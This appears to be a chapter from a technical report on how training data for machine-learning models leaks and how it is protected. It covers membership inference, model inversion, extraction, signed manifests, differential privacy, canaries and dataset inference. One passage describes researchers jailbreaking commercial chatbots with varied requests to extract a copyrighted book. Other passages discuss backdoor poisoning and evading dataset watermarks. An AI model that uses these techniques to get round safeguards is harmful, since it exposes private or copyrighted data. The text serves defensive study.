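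In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2017), Shokri, Stronati and colleagues used an earlier form of this attack against models that Google's and Amazon's commercial services had trained on shopping records. Half the records they tested had been in the training data, so guessing would be right half the time. Using only the models' outputs, the attack was right 94% of the time against Google's model and 74% against Amazon's.

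Large language models are harder targets because they train on an enormous amount of text, much of it used only once. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested strong attacks on models with up to a billion parameters. In realistic settings, when the attacks compared a random text from the training data with a random text from outside it, they correctly picked the training text less than 70% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

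Membership inference can't supply new data for training a surrogate model, because the attacker must already have each record they test. At best, it can pick out likely members from a large pool. Suppose 10,000 of a million public images were in the training set, and the attack recognises 10% of members while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the other images. It would flag 1,000 members and 990 non-members. The attacker would get a small dataset, only about half of it from the training set, and might do better by training the surrogate on the whole pool.

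### Model inversion

In model inversion, the attacker starts from an output and searches for an input that produces it. Against a face recogniser, they might choose a person's name, start with a blank image, and adjust the pixels step by step to raise the model's confidence that the image shows that person. This is the same gradient search that evasion uses, but with no limit on how much the image can change.

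In *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015) reconstructed faces from a recogniser trained on photographs of 40 people. Skilled crowd workers used the reconstructed faces to pick the right person from a line-up with up to 95% accuracy.

The result depended on every picture in a class showing the same person. If a class contains many different things, the search tends to find something typical of the class rather than any one record. Suppose the file scanner's confidence were highest at the average of each class. Searching for the most malicious file would then lead to (5.5,5.5), which is not one of the eight training files.

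Kim and colleagues say that modern inversion attacks still have this weakness. Many use an image generator to make results look realistic, but a realistic face may contain details that came from the generator rather than the private data. They also say that reconstructions get much worse when the model was trained on varied data.

An attacker could rebuild the scanner's model exactly from the two class averages. A neural network's boundary depends on far more than a typical member of each class, and a surrogate trained on inverted images would miss most of the variation in the real data.

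### Property inference

Some attacks reveal a fact about the dataset as a whole, such as the share of records that come from one country. An attacker can train some models on data with a given property and others on data without it, then train a classifier to tell the two groups of models apart. The attacker then runs that classifier on the target model to guess whether its training data has the property.

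An attacker who can also poison the training data can make a property of that data easier to detect. Suppose a malware scanner trains on 900 files, and 30% of the Android files among them are malicious. The attacker wants to know whether Android files make up 10% or 50% of the set, so they submit 100 Android files that the developers will label malicious.

| Android share of the original 900 files | Malicious Android files after poisoning | Likely answer for an unremarkable Android file |
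|---|---|---|
| A tenth (90 files) | 127 of 190, or 67% | Malicious |
| Half (450 files) | 235 of 550, or 43% | Harmless |

If the scanner follows the majority when it has no other evidence, the attacker can learn which case is true from a single query. Mahloujifar, Ghosh and Chase, who introduced this kind of attack in *Property Inference from Poisoning* (2021), tested it on census records and on emails from the energy company Enron. An attacker who controlled 9% to 10% of the training data chose correctly between two possible shares more than 90% of the time.

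An attacker could use such a fact to make their own dataset more like the target's. Class proportions are especially useful, because the rarer class was much easier to disguise in some of Alecci and colleagues' tests. But the attacker learns only one property from each attack and has to choose it in advance, so learning many properties this way would be slow.

### Verbatim extraction

Language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data word for word. The attacker's difficulty is recognising these passages among everything else the model writes. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) set out a method in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*:

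1. Generate a large amount of text from the model.
2. Rank the passages by how much more predictable they are to this model than to another model or a compression program.
3. Check the highest-ranked passages against the web or the training set.

The comparison in step 2 removes text that any model can predict easily, such as a single word repeated a hundred times. If a passage has a perplexity of 2 for the target and 40 for a smaller model, the target has probably memorised it. The researchers generated 600,000 samples from GPT-2, an early language model, and checked 1,800 candidates. Of these, 604 were memorised training text, and some contained people's names and contact details.

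Training a chatbot to behave as an assistant hides the text it has memorised but does not erase it. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever. After a while it stopped repeating the word and sometimes produced training text. They extracted more than 10,000 different memorised passages with about $200 of queries.

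More recent research has recovered nearly whole books. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few books almost completely, including *1984* and the first Harry Potter book, although most of the open models tested had not memorised most books.

In January 2026, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues extended the work to commercial chatbots in *Extracting books from production language models*. They gave each model the opening of a book, asked it to continue, and kept asking for more. Two of the models refused at first, so the researchers tried many random variations of the request until one worked. These are the shares of the first Harry Potter book that they recovered in long, nearly exact passages:

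| Model | Needed a jailbreak | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table is not a fair ranking. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Still, the experiment shows that a commercial product's safeguards don't necessarily stop someone from extracting a very long text.

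A famous book is unusually easy to extract because copies and quotations of it appear all over the web, and models memorise repeated text best. The attacker also knew how the book began. A private record that appeared once in the training data is much less likely to be extracted.

Even a complete extracted book would barely help an attacker train a surrogate model. The first Harry Potter book is about 100,000 tokens long, or roughly one part in 110 million of an 11-trillion-token training set. Extracted text is also a biased sample, since it is mostly text the model saw many times. An attacker who can send the many queries that extraction requires would usually do better to train a surrogate on the model's ordinary answers.

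Fine-tuning data may be an exception, because there is much less of it. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) prompted open models with the formatting markers that developers introduce in the later stages of training. The models produced many examples that closely resembled their fine-tuning data. A base model trained on these examples recovered a meaningful part of the original's performance. Attackers don't need a surrogate for an open model, because they can download its parameters, but the result suggests that a company's private fine-tuning data could leak through its model in useful amounts.

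### Labelling instructions and filtering rules

A leak that contains no training records can still reveal how developers shaped a model. The Next Web reported that the Mercor breach may have exposed data selection criteria, labelling protocols and training strategies. Nobody has confirmed this, but such documents could help an attacker considerably.

Labelling instructions tell people how to judge each example. Suppose a company trains a classifier to block dangerous chemistry questions, and its instructions tell labellers to allow questions about historical events. Someone with the instructions would know to try presenting a dangerous request as a question about history. They could also collect public questions and label them by the company's rules, perhaps using a language model. This dataset would share no records with the original, but its labels might separate allowed from blocked questions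 in nearly the same way.

A team measuring its leak premium can also test how much its internal labelling instructions would help an attacker. To do this, it adds to the comparison a surrogate trained on public data labelled according to those instructions. If that surrogate does almost as well as one trained on the real data, the instructions need the same protection as the data.

Filtering rules are more useful for poisoning. The filters in Graf and colleagues' simulation passed only 5.5% of comments. If an attacker who knew the rules could raise that to 50%, placing 250 documents would take about 20,000 random web pages instead of 190,000. The rules also show what the developers removed, and so which subjects the model may have seen little of.

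### Comparing the routes

| Route | What gets out | How complete it is | Use for a surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft from storage | Exact records, often with labels | Up to the whole dataset | High |
| Malicious training code | Exact or nearly exact records | From a few records to most of the dataset | High if thousands come out, but the attacker may already have the model |
| Verbatim extraction | Exact passages, mostly ones that appear many times | Usually a tiny share | Low, except perhaps for fine-tuning data |
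| Membership inference | A probable yes or no about a record the attacker has | One record at a time | Low |
| Model inversion | A typical example of a class | No real records in most cases | Low |
| Property inference | One fact about the whole dataset | No records | Low alone, but it can guide data collection |
| Leaked instructions and rules | How developers chose and labelled the data | No records | Possibly high when combined with public data |

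A leak that is useless for evasion can still do serious harm. One extracted medical record may expose a patient completely while revealing almost nothing about the model's decision boundary. A stolen set of vehicle photographs might help an enemy prepare an attack even if it contains no personal information.

Membership inference, inversion, property inference and extraction all require queries or the model's parameters. An attacker who has either often doesn't need a surrogate, so these attacks add little to the evasion threat against a public service. Theft from storage and malicious training code matter more because they can expose the data behind a model that outsiders can't reach.

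An enemy can't query the military's vehicle recogniser, so the most likely source of a damaging leak is a stored copy of the training images, including any that a contractor or cloud provider holds. An enemy that captured an aircraft carrying the model could attack the model directly and search its parameters for training images. A reviewer should therefore find out who supplied the training code as well as who stores the data.

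## Protecting training data from reading and tampering

A team that guards training data has to stop outsiders from reading it and stop anyone from changing it unnoticed. Most measures do only one of these. For example, encryption hides records from a thief, while a digital signature shows whether someone has altered them.

In May 2025, security agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance on securing the data behind AI systems. The guidance (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2025) lists ten practices, most of which a team can carry out in this order: list and classify the data, record its origins, check it on arrival, sign it, encrypt it, control access, isolate training, set binding requirements for suppliers, and delete data that is no longer needed.

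### Knowing what the data is and where it came from

An inventory lists every dataset and its copies, including backups and those held by labelling contractors and cloud providers. Each entry gets a sensitivity level, which determines who may see the data and how strongly the team protects it. The guidance advises giving an AI system's output the same level as its input, so a report on a secret photograph would also be secret. The same caution makes sense for the trained model, which may have memorised some of its training data. The inventory doesn't block attacks itself, but the later steps won't protect any copy it leaves out.

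The guidance recommends recording provenance in a signed ledger that people can add to but not edit. Each entry can include a hash of the previous one. If someone alters entry 40, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 41. Correcting entry 41 then breaks the match in entry 42, and so on. When developers crop or flip an image and keep the result, they store it as a new entry with a note of the change.

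A ledger exposes later edits and lets the team find everything that came from a bad source, but it can't show that the first entry was true. Content credentials, which attach a signed history to a picture or video, have the same limit. They can show who made and edited a file, but a person can sign a false picture.

Checks during collection guard against changes made to data between publication and download. The guidance asks curators to publish a hash of every item, and users to discard any download that doesn't match its hash. For sites that publish snapshots, such as Wikipedia, it recommends copying pages in random order or freezing edits until reviewers have checked them. Either measure forces an attacker to keep a false edit in place for longer.

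Ordinary web crawls are harder to check because nobody has recorded a trusted first version, and legitimate pages change all the time. The guidance suggests accepting an item, such as a picture with its caption, only if it appears on many different websites. An attacker would then have to control many sites, but the team would lose accurate information found on only one site. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise organisations that can't check web-crawled data properly to avoid it for now.

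Some of the guidance on poisoning looks weak in light of later experiments. It recommends adding clean data to outnumber the poison, but Souly and colleagues found that this made little difference to backdoors, and in Clarke and colleagues' tests it strengthened them. The guidance also treats abrupt changes in a model's performance as a likely sign of attack and gradual ones as likely to be ordinary drift. But an attacker can poison data gradually, and a backdoor may have no measurable effect until its trigger appears.

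### A signed manifest

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different string, and if the function is sound, nobody can feasibly make a second file with the same string. A digital signature adds evidence of who approved the file. The signer creates the signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it.

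Suppose the file scanner's developers have their eight original files and accept a ninth from a public upload site. The ninth file, at (8,8), is malware that the uploader has labelled harmless. The developers protect the dataset as follows:

1. They hash each record together with its label and source.
2. They list the hashes in a manifest, along with the number of records and a version number.
3. A data manager signs the manifest, using a private key that the storage system can't reach.
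4. Before each training run, software checks the signature, hashes every record again and compares the results with the manifest.

After step 3, an intruder changes the label of the malicious file at (5,5) to "harmless". The hashes in this table are invented and shortened.

| Record | Source | When signed | Hash | Before training | Hash | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staff | (1,1), harmless | 7c1e | (1,1), harmless | 7c1e | Passes |
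| 5 | Staff | (5,5), malicious | 93d2 | (5,5), harmless | 1fa8 | Fails |
| 9 | Upload site | (8,8), harmless | e650 | (8,8), harmless | e650 | Passes |

Record 5 fails, so training stops. The guidance then calls for a full audit of the database. If the intruder had also changed the manifest's entry to 1fa8, the record would have passed but the signature would have failed. The record count shows if records have been added or deleted. The version number shows if an intruder has restored an older dataset with its genuine signature, provided the software knows which version is current.

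Record 9 passes every check because its label was already false when the developers hashed it. The matching hash shows only that nobody has changed the record since. With both false labels, the scanner's boundary would be about x + y = 8.83. Restoring record 5 lowers this to x + y = 8.3, still well above the correct value of 7, so the scanner would pass a malicious file at (4,4). If an analyst later recognises record 9 as malware, they can use the source field to find other records from the same site.

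Signed data can still be poisoned, because an insider with the private key can sign bad data deliberately and an honest manager can sign it without examining it. The guidance asks whoever revises a record to sign the revision, which at least shows whose key approved a bad change. It also recommends signature standards designed to resist quantum computers.

### Encryption, access and isolated training

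Encryption makes data unreadable without a key. The guidance recommends AES-256, a standard cipher, for stored data and encrypted connections for data moving between machines. Someone who steals an encrypted backup can't read it if the owner kept the key elsewhere.

Encrypted storage normally decrypts files for any account with permission to read them. It therefore usually can't stop copying by a dishonest employee with access or by an intruder who misuses internal credentials, as the one at Fireworks AI did. Encryption also can't remove poison that is already in the data, such as a poisoned web page the team downloaded.

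Access controls limit how much one account can read or change. Reading and writing should be separate permissions, because a training program needs to read the dataset but rarely needs to change it. A labeller needs access only to the current batch. In the earlier customer-service example, each contractor worked on 500 of 20,000 records. If a contractor's account can open only those records, a stolen password exposes 2.5% of the data.

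Logs should record reading as well as writing, because a thief may copy data without changing it. People shouldn't be able to edit the logs of their own activity. An alert for unusually large downloads could catch a thief in a hurry, but one who copies a few hundred records a day may look like an ordinary user.

During training, one program can read the whole dataset. The team can run it on machines with no internet connection, allow only code that a second person has reviewed, and check the signed manifest immediately before the run. Disconnecting the machines stops the program from sending records out over the network, but the code still needs review because it could hide records in the model's parameters.

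### Suppliers, deletion and evidence

The guidance suggests requiring dataset and model suppliers to certify that their products contain no known compromised data. This is a weak promise because a supplier that never checks its data can truthfully say it knows of none. A contract is more useful if it also requires the supplier to describe its checks, name every subcontractor that holds a copy, report breaches quickly and delete the data when the work ends. These terms don't prevent break-ins, but they reduce the number of copies and help the customer know where they are.

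Deleting training data reduces what a future thief can take. A team can overwrite a drive, or encrypt it from the start and later destroy the key. The team also has to have backups and suppliers' copies deleted. Deleting a record doesn't remove its influence from a model trained on it, and can't recover a stolen copy.

Deletion can also destroy evidence that investigators need. Keeping the signed manifest after deleting the records would let the team recognise an exact copy if one turned up elsewhere. But the manifest still needs protection, because if a record contains only a few predictable details, an attacker can hash every possibility and see which one matches the manifest.

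A reviewer should ask for evidence that each step happened, and test it where possible:

| Step | Evidence | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | A dated list of datasets, copies and owners | Search the company's storage for a copy that the list omits |
| Provenance | The signed ledger | Trace 20 random records back to their sources |
| Checks at collection | Logs of rejected items | Alter a test file and see whether the system rejects it |
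| Hashing and signing | The manifest and the result of each check | Change one record in a test copy and see whether training stops |
| Encryption | Settings, and a list of who can use the keys | Try to open a backup without the key |
| Access control | Permissions and access logs | Look for former staff, then read a test record and find the entry in the log |
| Isolated training | Network rules and code approvals | Try to send a harmless file out of the training machine |
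| Suppliers | Contracts, certificates and lists of subcontractors | Ask a supplier to locate every copy of one dataset |
| Deletion | Records of erased drives and destroyed keys | Try to restore a deleted dataset from backup |

### Keeping data hidden during training

A processor normally has to decrypt data before it can work on it, so whoever controls the machine may be able to read the data in memory. Confidential computing addresses this with a secure enclave, an isolated part of a machine whose memory other programs can't read. A team that trains a model on a cloud provider's machine might use one as follows:

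1. The team sends its data in encrypted form.
2. The enclave loads the training code, and the chip signs a hash of that code with a key built into the hardware.
3. The team checks the signature and confirms that the hash matches the code it approved. Engineers call this attestation.
4. The team sends the decryption key to the enclave, which trains the model and returns it in encrypted form.

Training inside a secure enclave can keep the data from a cloud administrator or another customer on the same machine. Attestation identifies the code but doesn't show that it is safe. If the team has approved code that hides records in the model, the enclave will still run it. The enclave also won't prevent training on poisoned data. The team has to trust the chip's maker, too. Enclaves can also leak information through side channels. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* notes that the timing of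 a computation, or its pattern of memory access, can help an attacker recover keys or parts of encrypted data.

Cryptography can reduce the need to trust hardware. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, and secure multi-party computation lets several organisations calculate a joint result without showing one another their data. An older explainer, NIST's *Threat Models for Differential Privacy*, describes both as usually several orders of magnitude slower than ordinary computing, though improving quickly. If training ran a thousand times slower, a one-hour run would take about six weeks.

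In federated learning, the data stays with the organisations that collected it. A central server sends each organisation the current model, each trains it on its own records, and the server combines the changes they send back. Suppose company A has harmless files at (1,1) and (2,1), and company B has harmless files at (1,2) and (2,2). Each company sends the server the average of its own files, (1.5,1) from A and (1.5,2) from B. The server averages these to get (1.5,1.5), the same result as before, without receiving the files.

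An attacker who breaks into the server would find no training files, but what the companies send can still reveal records. For example, if company A had only one file, the average it sends would be that file. Federated learning also usually gives every participant a copy of the shared model. An attacker who controls one participant can use that copy to prepare white-box evasion attacks, which may be worse than stealing part of the data.

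A participant can poison the model without inventing any records. If company B sends (8,8.5) instead of its true average, the combined average becomes (4.75,4.75) and the boundary moves to x + y = 10.25. This one false message does as much damage as the four false files at (8,8) did earlier.

The server can reject suspicious updates, but Vassilev and colleagues report that determined attackers can design updates to get past these checks. They add that an attacker usually has to control many participants to ruin a model's general accuracy, and that most backdoors fade if the attacker stops taking part. Multi-party computation can hide individual updates from the server, but this makes false updates harder to find.

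### What differential privacy promises

Enclaves and federated learning protect records during training, but a finished model may still reveal some of them. Differential privacy limits how much the result can depend on any one person's data. NIST (2023) sets out the definition in draft guidelines, which Near, Darais and colleagues (2025) completed as *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*. A training method M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ in one person's data, and any set of outcomes S,

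Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S].

Pr means probability, and the training method must involve some randomness. A smaller ε gives more privacy. (This ε is unrelated to the ε in the formulas for poisoning and evasion.) If ε is 1 and an outcome has a 1% chance without someone's record, its chance with the record must lie between about 0.37% and 2.7%.

The definition also limits membership inference. Suppose an attacker begins with no idea whether a record was in the training data, and gives it a 50% chance. This table shows how sure the finished model could make them in the worst case:

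| ε | e^ε | Highest possible confidence that the record was included |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73.1% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 88.1% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |
| 19.61 | About 330 million | Almost 100% |

The last value comes from the 2020 US Census. A large ε provides almost no formal guarantee, but it doesn't prove that an attacker can learn anything, because the figures are upper limits and the mathematics behind them is often too cautious. Vassilev and colleagues recommend also testing the model directly. Developers can add invented, unique records, called canaries, to the training data and measure how much the trained model reveals about them.

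Most private training uses DP-SGD, a variant of gradient descent. The software computes the slopes for each record separately, scales down any set whose combined length exceeds a limit, adds random noise to the total and then updates the model. When the file scanner's guess for the harmless average was (0,0), the file at (1,1) contributed slopes with a combined length of 2.8. A false file at (8,8) would contribute 22.6, but a limit of 3 would reduce its effect to slightly more than the real file's. The limit weakens some poisoning this way, although many false files together can still shift the guess. The noise would help hide whether either file was in the training data.

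### What differential privacy costs

When Google released VaultGemma in September 2025, it was the largest open language model trained with differential privacy from the start, with a billion parameters. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report in *VaultGemma* that they used the same training data as for Gemma 2, an earlier Google model, and kept ε to at most 2, with a tiny probability, δ, that this limit fails. Each training step used about 518,000 sequences of text, because using more sequences at once makes the noise smaller relative to what the model is learning.

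| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a likely continuation) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

Google's announcement, also called *VaultGemma*, by Sinha and McKenna (2025), puts private training about five years behind ordinary training. The gap with Gemma 3 is probably not all due to privacy, because Gemma 3 also has a newer design and a different training recipe. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) found that private training also reduced factual accuracy. On Wikipedia material, 22.0% of the facts VaultGemma stated were correct, compared with 26.6% for the weakest of the ordinary Gemma models.

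A team can instead apply differential privacy only to fine-tuning, which is less demanding but leaves the original training data unprotected. The loss of usefulness varies widely between models. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) compared private and ordinary fine-tuning on several measures of usefulness. With ε at 3, four scores fell by 0.15 to 0.50 for a Llama model with one billion parameters, but by only 0.04 to 0.13 for a Gemma model with two billion. Relaxing ε to 8 raised the Gemma model's scores by at most about 0.02.

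The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. VaultGemma protects sequences of 1,024 tokens and treats repeated sequences as separate records. Its developers' sampling could include the same document up to seven times, which could raise the effective ε for that document to as high as 14 and allow a ratio of about 1.2 million.

Google tested VaultGemma on about a million random samples and detected no memorised text. *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (Diwan, Wang and Alabi) instead tested passages that appear at least five times in the Pile, a public training corpus. Given the first 50 tokens of each passage, VaultGemma reproduced the next 50 exactly in 7.6% of cases, compared with 10.9% for an ordinary Gemma 2 model with about twice as many parameters and 10.7% for a Llama model of VaultGemma's size. Google's guarantee never covered repeated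 text, so these results don't contradict it, but someone whose details appear on many web pages gets much less protection than "ε = 2" suggests. Removing duplicates before training would help, and where one person has many records, the developers can define the protected unit as everything from that person.

### Why a stolen database is still exposed

Differential privacy applies to the output of training. The original records are still stored without added noise, and a thief can copy them. According to NIST's draft, a breach of raw data completely nullifies the privacy guarantee.

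Local differential privacy protects people's true records even if the collected data is stolen, because people add noise to their data before sending it and the collector never has the originals. The noise from each person adds up, however, so the results are much less accurate. Apple has used this method to estimate which emojis are popular, but according to NIST's explainer, it is typically unsuitable for machine learning.

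Differential privacy does little against evasion, even when nobody steals the data. It hides the details of individual records but keeps the patterns that many records share, and transfer attacks seem to exploit mostly those patterns. An attacker can also still copy the model by querying it. Vassilev and colleagues add that several tests found differential privacy ineffective against property inference.

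### Privacy may cost robustness

Some defences against reconstructing training images may make evasion easier. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, studied model inversion against face recognisers, with the attacker holding the parameters. Developers of several defences had assumed that they worked by reducing how much a model depends on its training images. Torp and colleagues found three results that don't fit this explanation:

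- Effective defences did not substantially lower the usual measure of that dependence.
- A model that had memorised randomly assigned labels depended heavily on its training images but resisted reconstruction.
- Models trained with more than 97% of each image's pixels removed were still open to reconstruction.

They attribute the protection to non-robust features, the brittle patterns that Ilyas and colleagues described. A model that recognises someone by patterns that mean nothing to people gives an attacker little to build a recognisable face from. But relying on those patterns also makes the model easier to evade. For three of the defences, the relationship between robust accuracy and protection against reconstruction was almost perfectly linear. Each percentage point of protection reduced robust accuracy by between 0.31 and 5.4 points, depending on how large a change the evasion attack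 could make.

Torp and colleagues then tested the explanation by reversing adversarial training, so that the model learned to rely on brittle patterns. The share of reconstructions that another model matched to the right person fell from 84% to 6.5%. This is stronger evidence than the correlation alone because they changed the suspected cause and saw the predicted effect.

The result is limited to face images and attackers who have the parameters, and the seven existing defences in the comparison don't include differential privacy. It also isn't evidence against encryption or access control, which don't change the model's features. A team should measure robust accuracy before and after adding any defence against inversion. The vehicle recogniser's developers should probably do without one, because evasion is their main threat and an enemy would gain little from recovering a typical picture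 of a tank. A company that puts a face recogniser in every customer's phone has a harder choice, because evasion and inversion could hurt the same people.

### What the law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires high-risk AI systems to include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, the poisoning of pre-trained components, adversarial examples and confidentiality attacks. High-risk systems include many used in employment, education and law enforcement, as well as safety components of some products.

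These duties don't apply yet. A regulation amending the Act came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, but Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* points out that it left the existing duties for general-purpose models in place. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the current dates:

| Duties | Systems or models | Date |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | Released since 2 August 2025 | Already apply |
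| General-purpose models | Released earlier | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk systems, including Article 15 | Listed uses such as employment and law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems, including Article 15 | Part of regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

Article 15 doesn't specify how much protection is enough. European standards will give the details, and a company that follows them will be presumed to comply. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026), the postponement gives the standards committee time to publish them. Until then, a company can keep the kind of evidence that Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* lists, such as documented error rates and reports of robustness tests.

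Most of the systems in the earlier examples fall outside Article 15. The Act excludes systems built only for military use, such as the vehicle recogniser, and an ordinary malware scanner is unlikely to count as high-risk. The public language model comes under the rules for general-purpose models, which require adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models and their physical infrastructure. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires appropriate security for any personal information in training data, whatever kind of model the data trains.

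The joint guidance from the US and its allies is voluntary, as is NIST's taxonomy of attacks. But the guidance cites some technical standards that certain organisations must follow. US federal agencies, for example, must use cryptographic modules approved under the current standard, FIPS 140-3. Other organisations often meet such standards because their customers require it by contract.

### Secrecy and openness

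The AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Copyright holders can use it to check whether a developer may have used their work, and auditors can check whether the sources suit the model's purpose. But its list of heavily used websites also shows attackers where to post poisoned data and where to collect data for a surrogate model.

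The expired-domain and Wikipedia attacks both depend on this kind of openness. But if curators hid their lists of addresses and hashes, outsiders couldn't check that their downloads matched the original or warn that a domain had changed owners.

Some details about training data help attackers far more than they help the public. Copyright holders need to know which sites a developer copied, but not exactly when it will copy them next. Auditors may need filtering rules and labelling instructions, which a developer can show them under a confidentiality agreement. Publishing a source list after collection helps poisoners less than publishing it beforehand, but it can still help them because developers often return to the same sites for the next model.

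A developer can publish one hash of the whole signed manifest when training begins, without publishing the records. If an auditor later inspects the dataset in private, matching hashes will show that the developer hasn't substituted a cleaner version since. Publishing a separate hash for every record would be riskier, because anyone with an exact copy of a record could carry out a perfect membership inference attack, checking whether the record was in the training set without querying the model.

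For a model trained mostly on public web pages, the case for openness is strong, since attackers can already collect much of the same data. Private fine-tuning records and the recogniser's photographs need more secrecy. A developer who is unsure can extend the leak-premium test by training one more surrogate on data collected using the proposed summary. If attacks built on that surrogate succeed against the real model hardly more often than attacks built on a surrogate trained on ordinary public data, the summary would be of little help for evasion. The developer should judge separately whether a poisoner could use the summary to choose where to place poisoned data.

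## Responding when training data has leaked or been altered

A thief who copies a dataset leaves the original in place, so the owner may notice nothing until someone uses the copy. Altered data is easier to detect if the owner has a trustworthy record of its original contents. The two cases need different responses because tampering may poison any model trained on the altered data, whereas theft leaves the model unchanged but may make it easier to attack.

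### Signs of a leak or a change

| Sign | What it suggests | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual downloads in the access logs | Someone read the data | Slow copying, or theft of a supplier's copy |
| A failed hash or signature check | Someone changed the data | Records that were already false when the team signed them |
| Use of a canary record | Someone read the data | A thief who never touches that record |
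| A dataset watermark in another model | Someone trained on the data | A model the owner can't query, or a thief who removes the mark |
| A positive dataset inference test | Someone trained on the data | A model the owner can't query |

Canaries, the invented records that can test how much a model reveals, can also expose a leak if one turns up outside the dataset. A fake password works well because a thief is likely to try it, and the attempt sets off an alert. If each supplier's copy contains a different canary, the alert also shows which copy leaked. The owner's training program should skip the canaries, because the model might otherwise memorise one and repeat it to a user, causing a false alarm.

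In 2026, the industrial security company Dragos put canaries in about two million prompts and sent them to AI services, an experiment that HD Moore (2026) describes in *Three breaches, endless leaks*. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that each prompt contained unique web links and working credentials, including keys to empty Amazon accounts. The canaries exposed break-ins at three companies that host models. The earliest break-in dated from mid-July, and none of the companies knew until Dragos told them. In the largest, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, and tried some of the keys within hours. Resellers and a Chinese AI lab also used planted keys or links, often even though Dragos had chosen a setting to tell providers not to keep its prompts.

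OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many such companies, responded by dropping three of them. An endpoint is one company's access point for one model. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) reports that it also stopped listing 125 endpoints as keeping no data, some only as a precaution. These endpoints must pass a check to regain that status, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026).

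Dragos planted its canaries in prompts rather than training sets. Thieves who search stolen prompts for passwords will probably try a key quickly. But an unused canary in a training set is weak evidence that the data is safe, because someone who steals photographs to train a surrogate model may never open the text file that contains the key.

### Testing whether another model used the data

Canaries can also help show that someone trained a model on stolen records. Ordinary membership inference is poor proof, because the owner has to know how the model would have responded to a record if it had not been trained on it. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) recommends choosing the canary at random from a set of candidates. Suppose a team writes 1,000 invented sentences of the same form, puts one at random in the dataset and keeps the other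 999 secret. A model that was not trained on the dataset would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of assigning the planted sentence the highest probability of all. With two canaries from separate lists of 1,000, the chance of both ranking first would be one in a million.

A dataset watermark is a pattern that the owner adds to many records so that a model trained on them behaves in a recognisable way. Some watermarks are backdoors, which the owner can test for with a secret trigger. They also put a backdoor in the owner's own model, and anyone who discovers the trigger can use it. Other watermarks slightly change the model's confidence without causing wrong answers.

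Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evading Data Provenance in Deep Neural Networks*, defeated all 11 watermarking and fingerprinting methods they tested on image classifiers. Their attack trains a "teacher" model on the stolen dataset, then uses it to label unrelated images. A second model, the "student", trains only on those images and labels. The student learns the task but is probably never exposed to the watermark, because ordinary images don't contain the trigger. A watermark test can still catch a careless thief, but a suspect may have used the stolen data even if the test is negative.

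Dataset inference combines weak membership evidence from many records, usually by comparing them with similar records that the suspect model can't have seen, and it doesn't require the data to have been marked. Suppose a membership test is right about 52% of the time on records the model trained on, when guessing would be right 50% of the time. One answer is very weak evidence, but 5,200 correct answers out of 10,000 would be four standard deviations above chance.

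Dataset inference needs a fair comparison, which is hard to find. *Holmes* (2025) found that the method wrongly flagged independently trained image models in every case it tested, because their training data resembled the owner's. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) reduces false positives by generating comparison texts and correcting for the differences between real and generated writing. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) instead fine-tunes several reference models on the owner's data and checks whether the suspect model's answers are closer to those of the fine-tuned models or to those of the originals.

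A newer method estimates how much of a dataset a model was trained on. Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues (2026) tested it on five image generators in *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data*. For one model, the estimated share was off by 5.8 percentage points on average, and a test with 1,000 images took about 43 minutes on one graphics processor. They left out the case in which the model had used none of the images, so a small positive estimate doesn't prove that the model used any.

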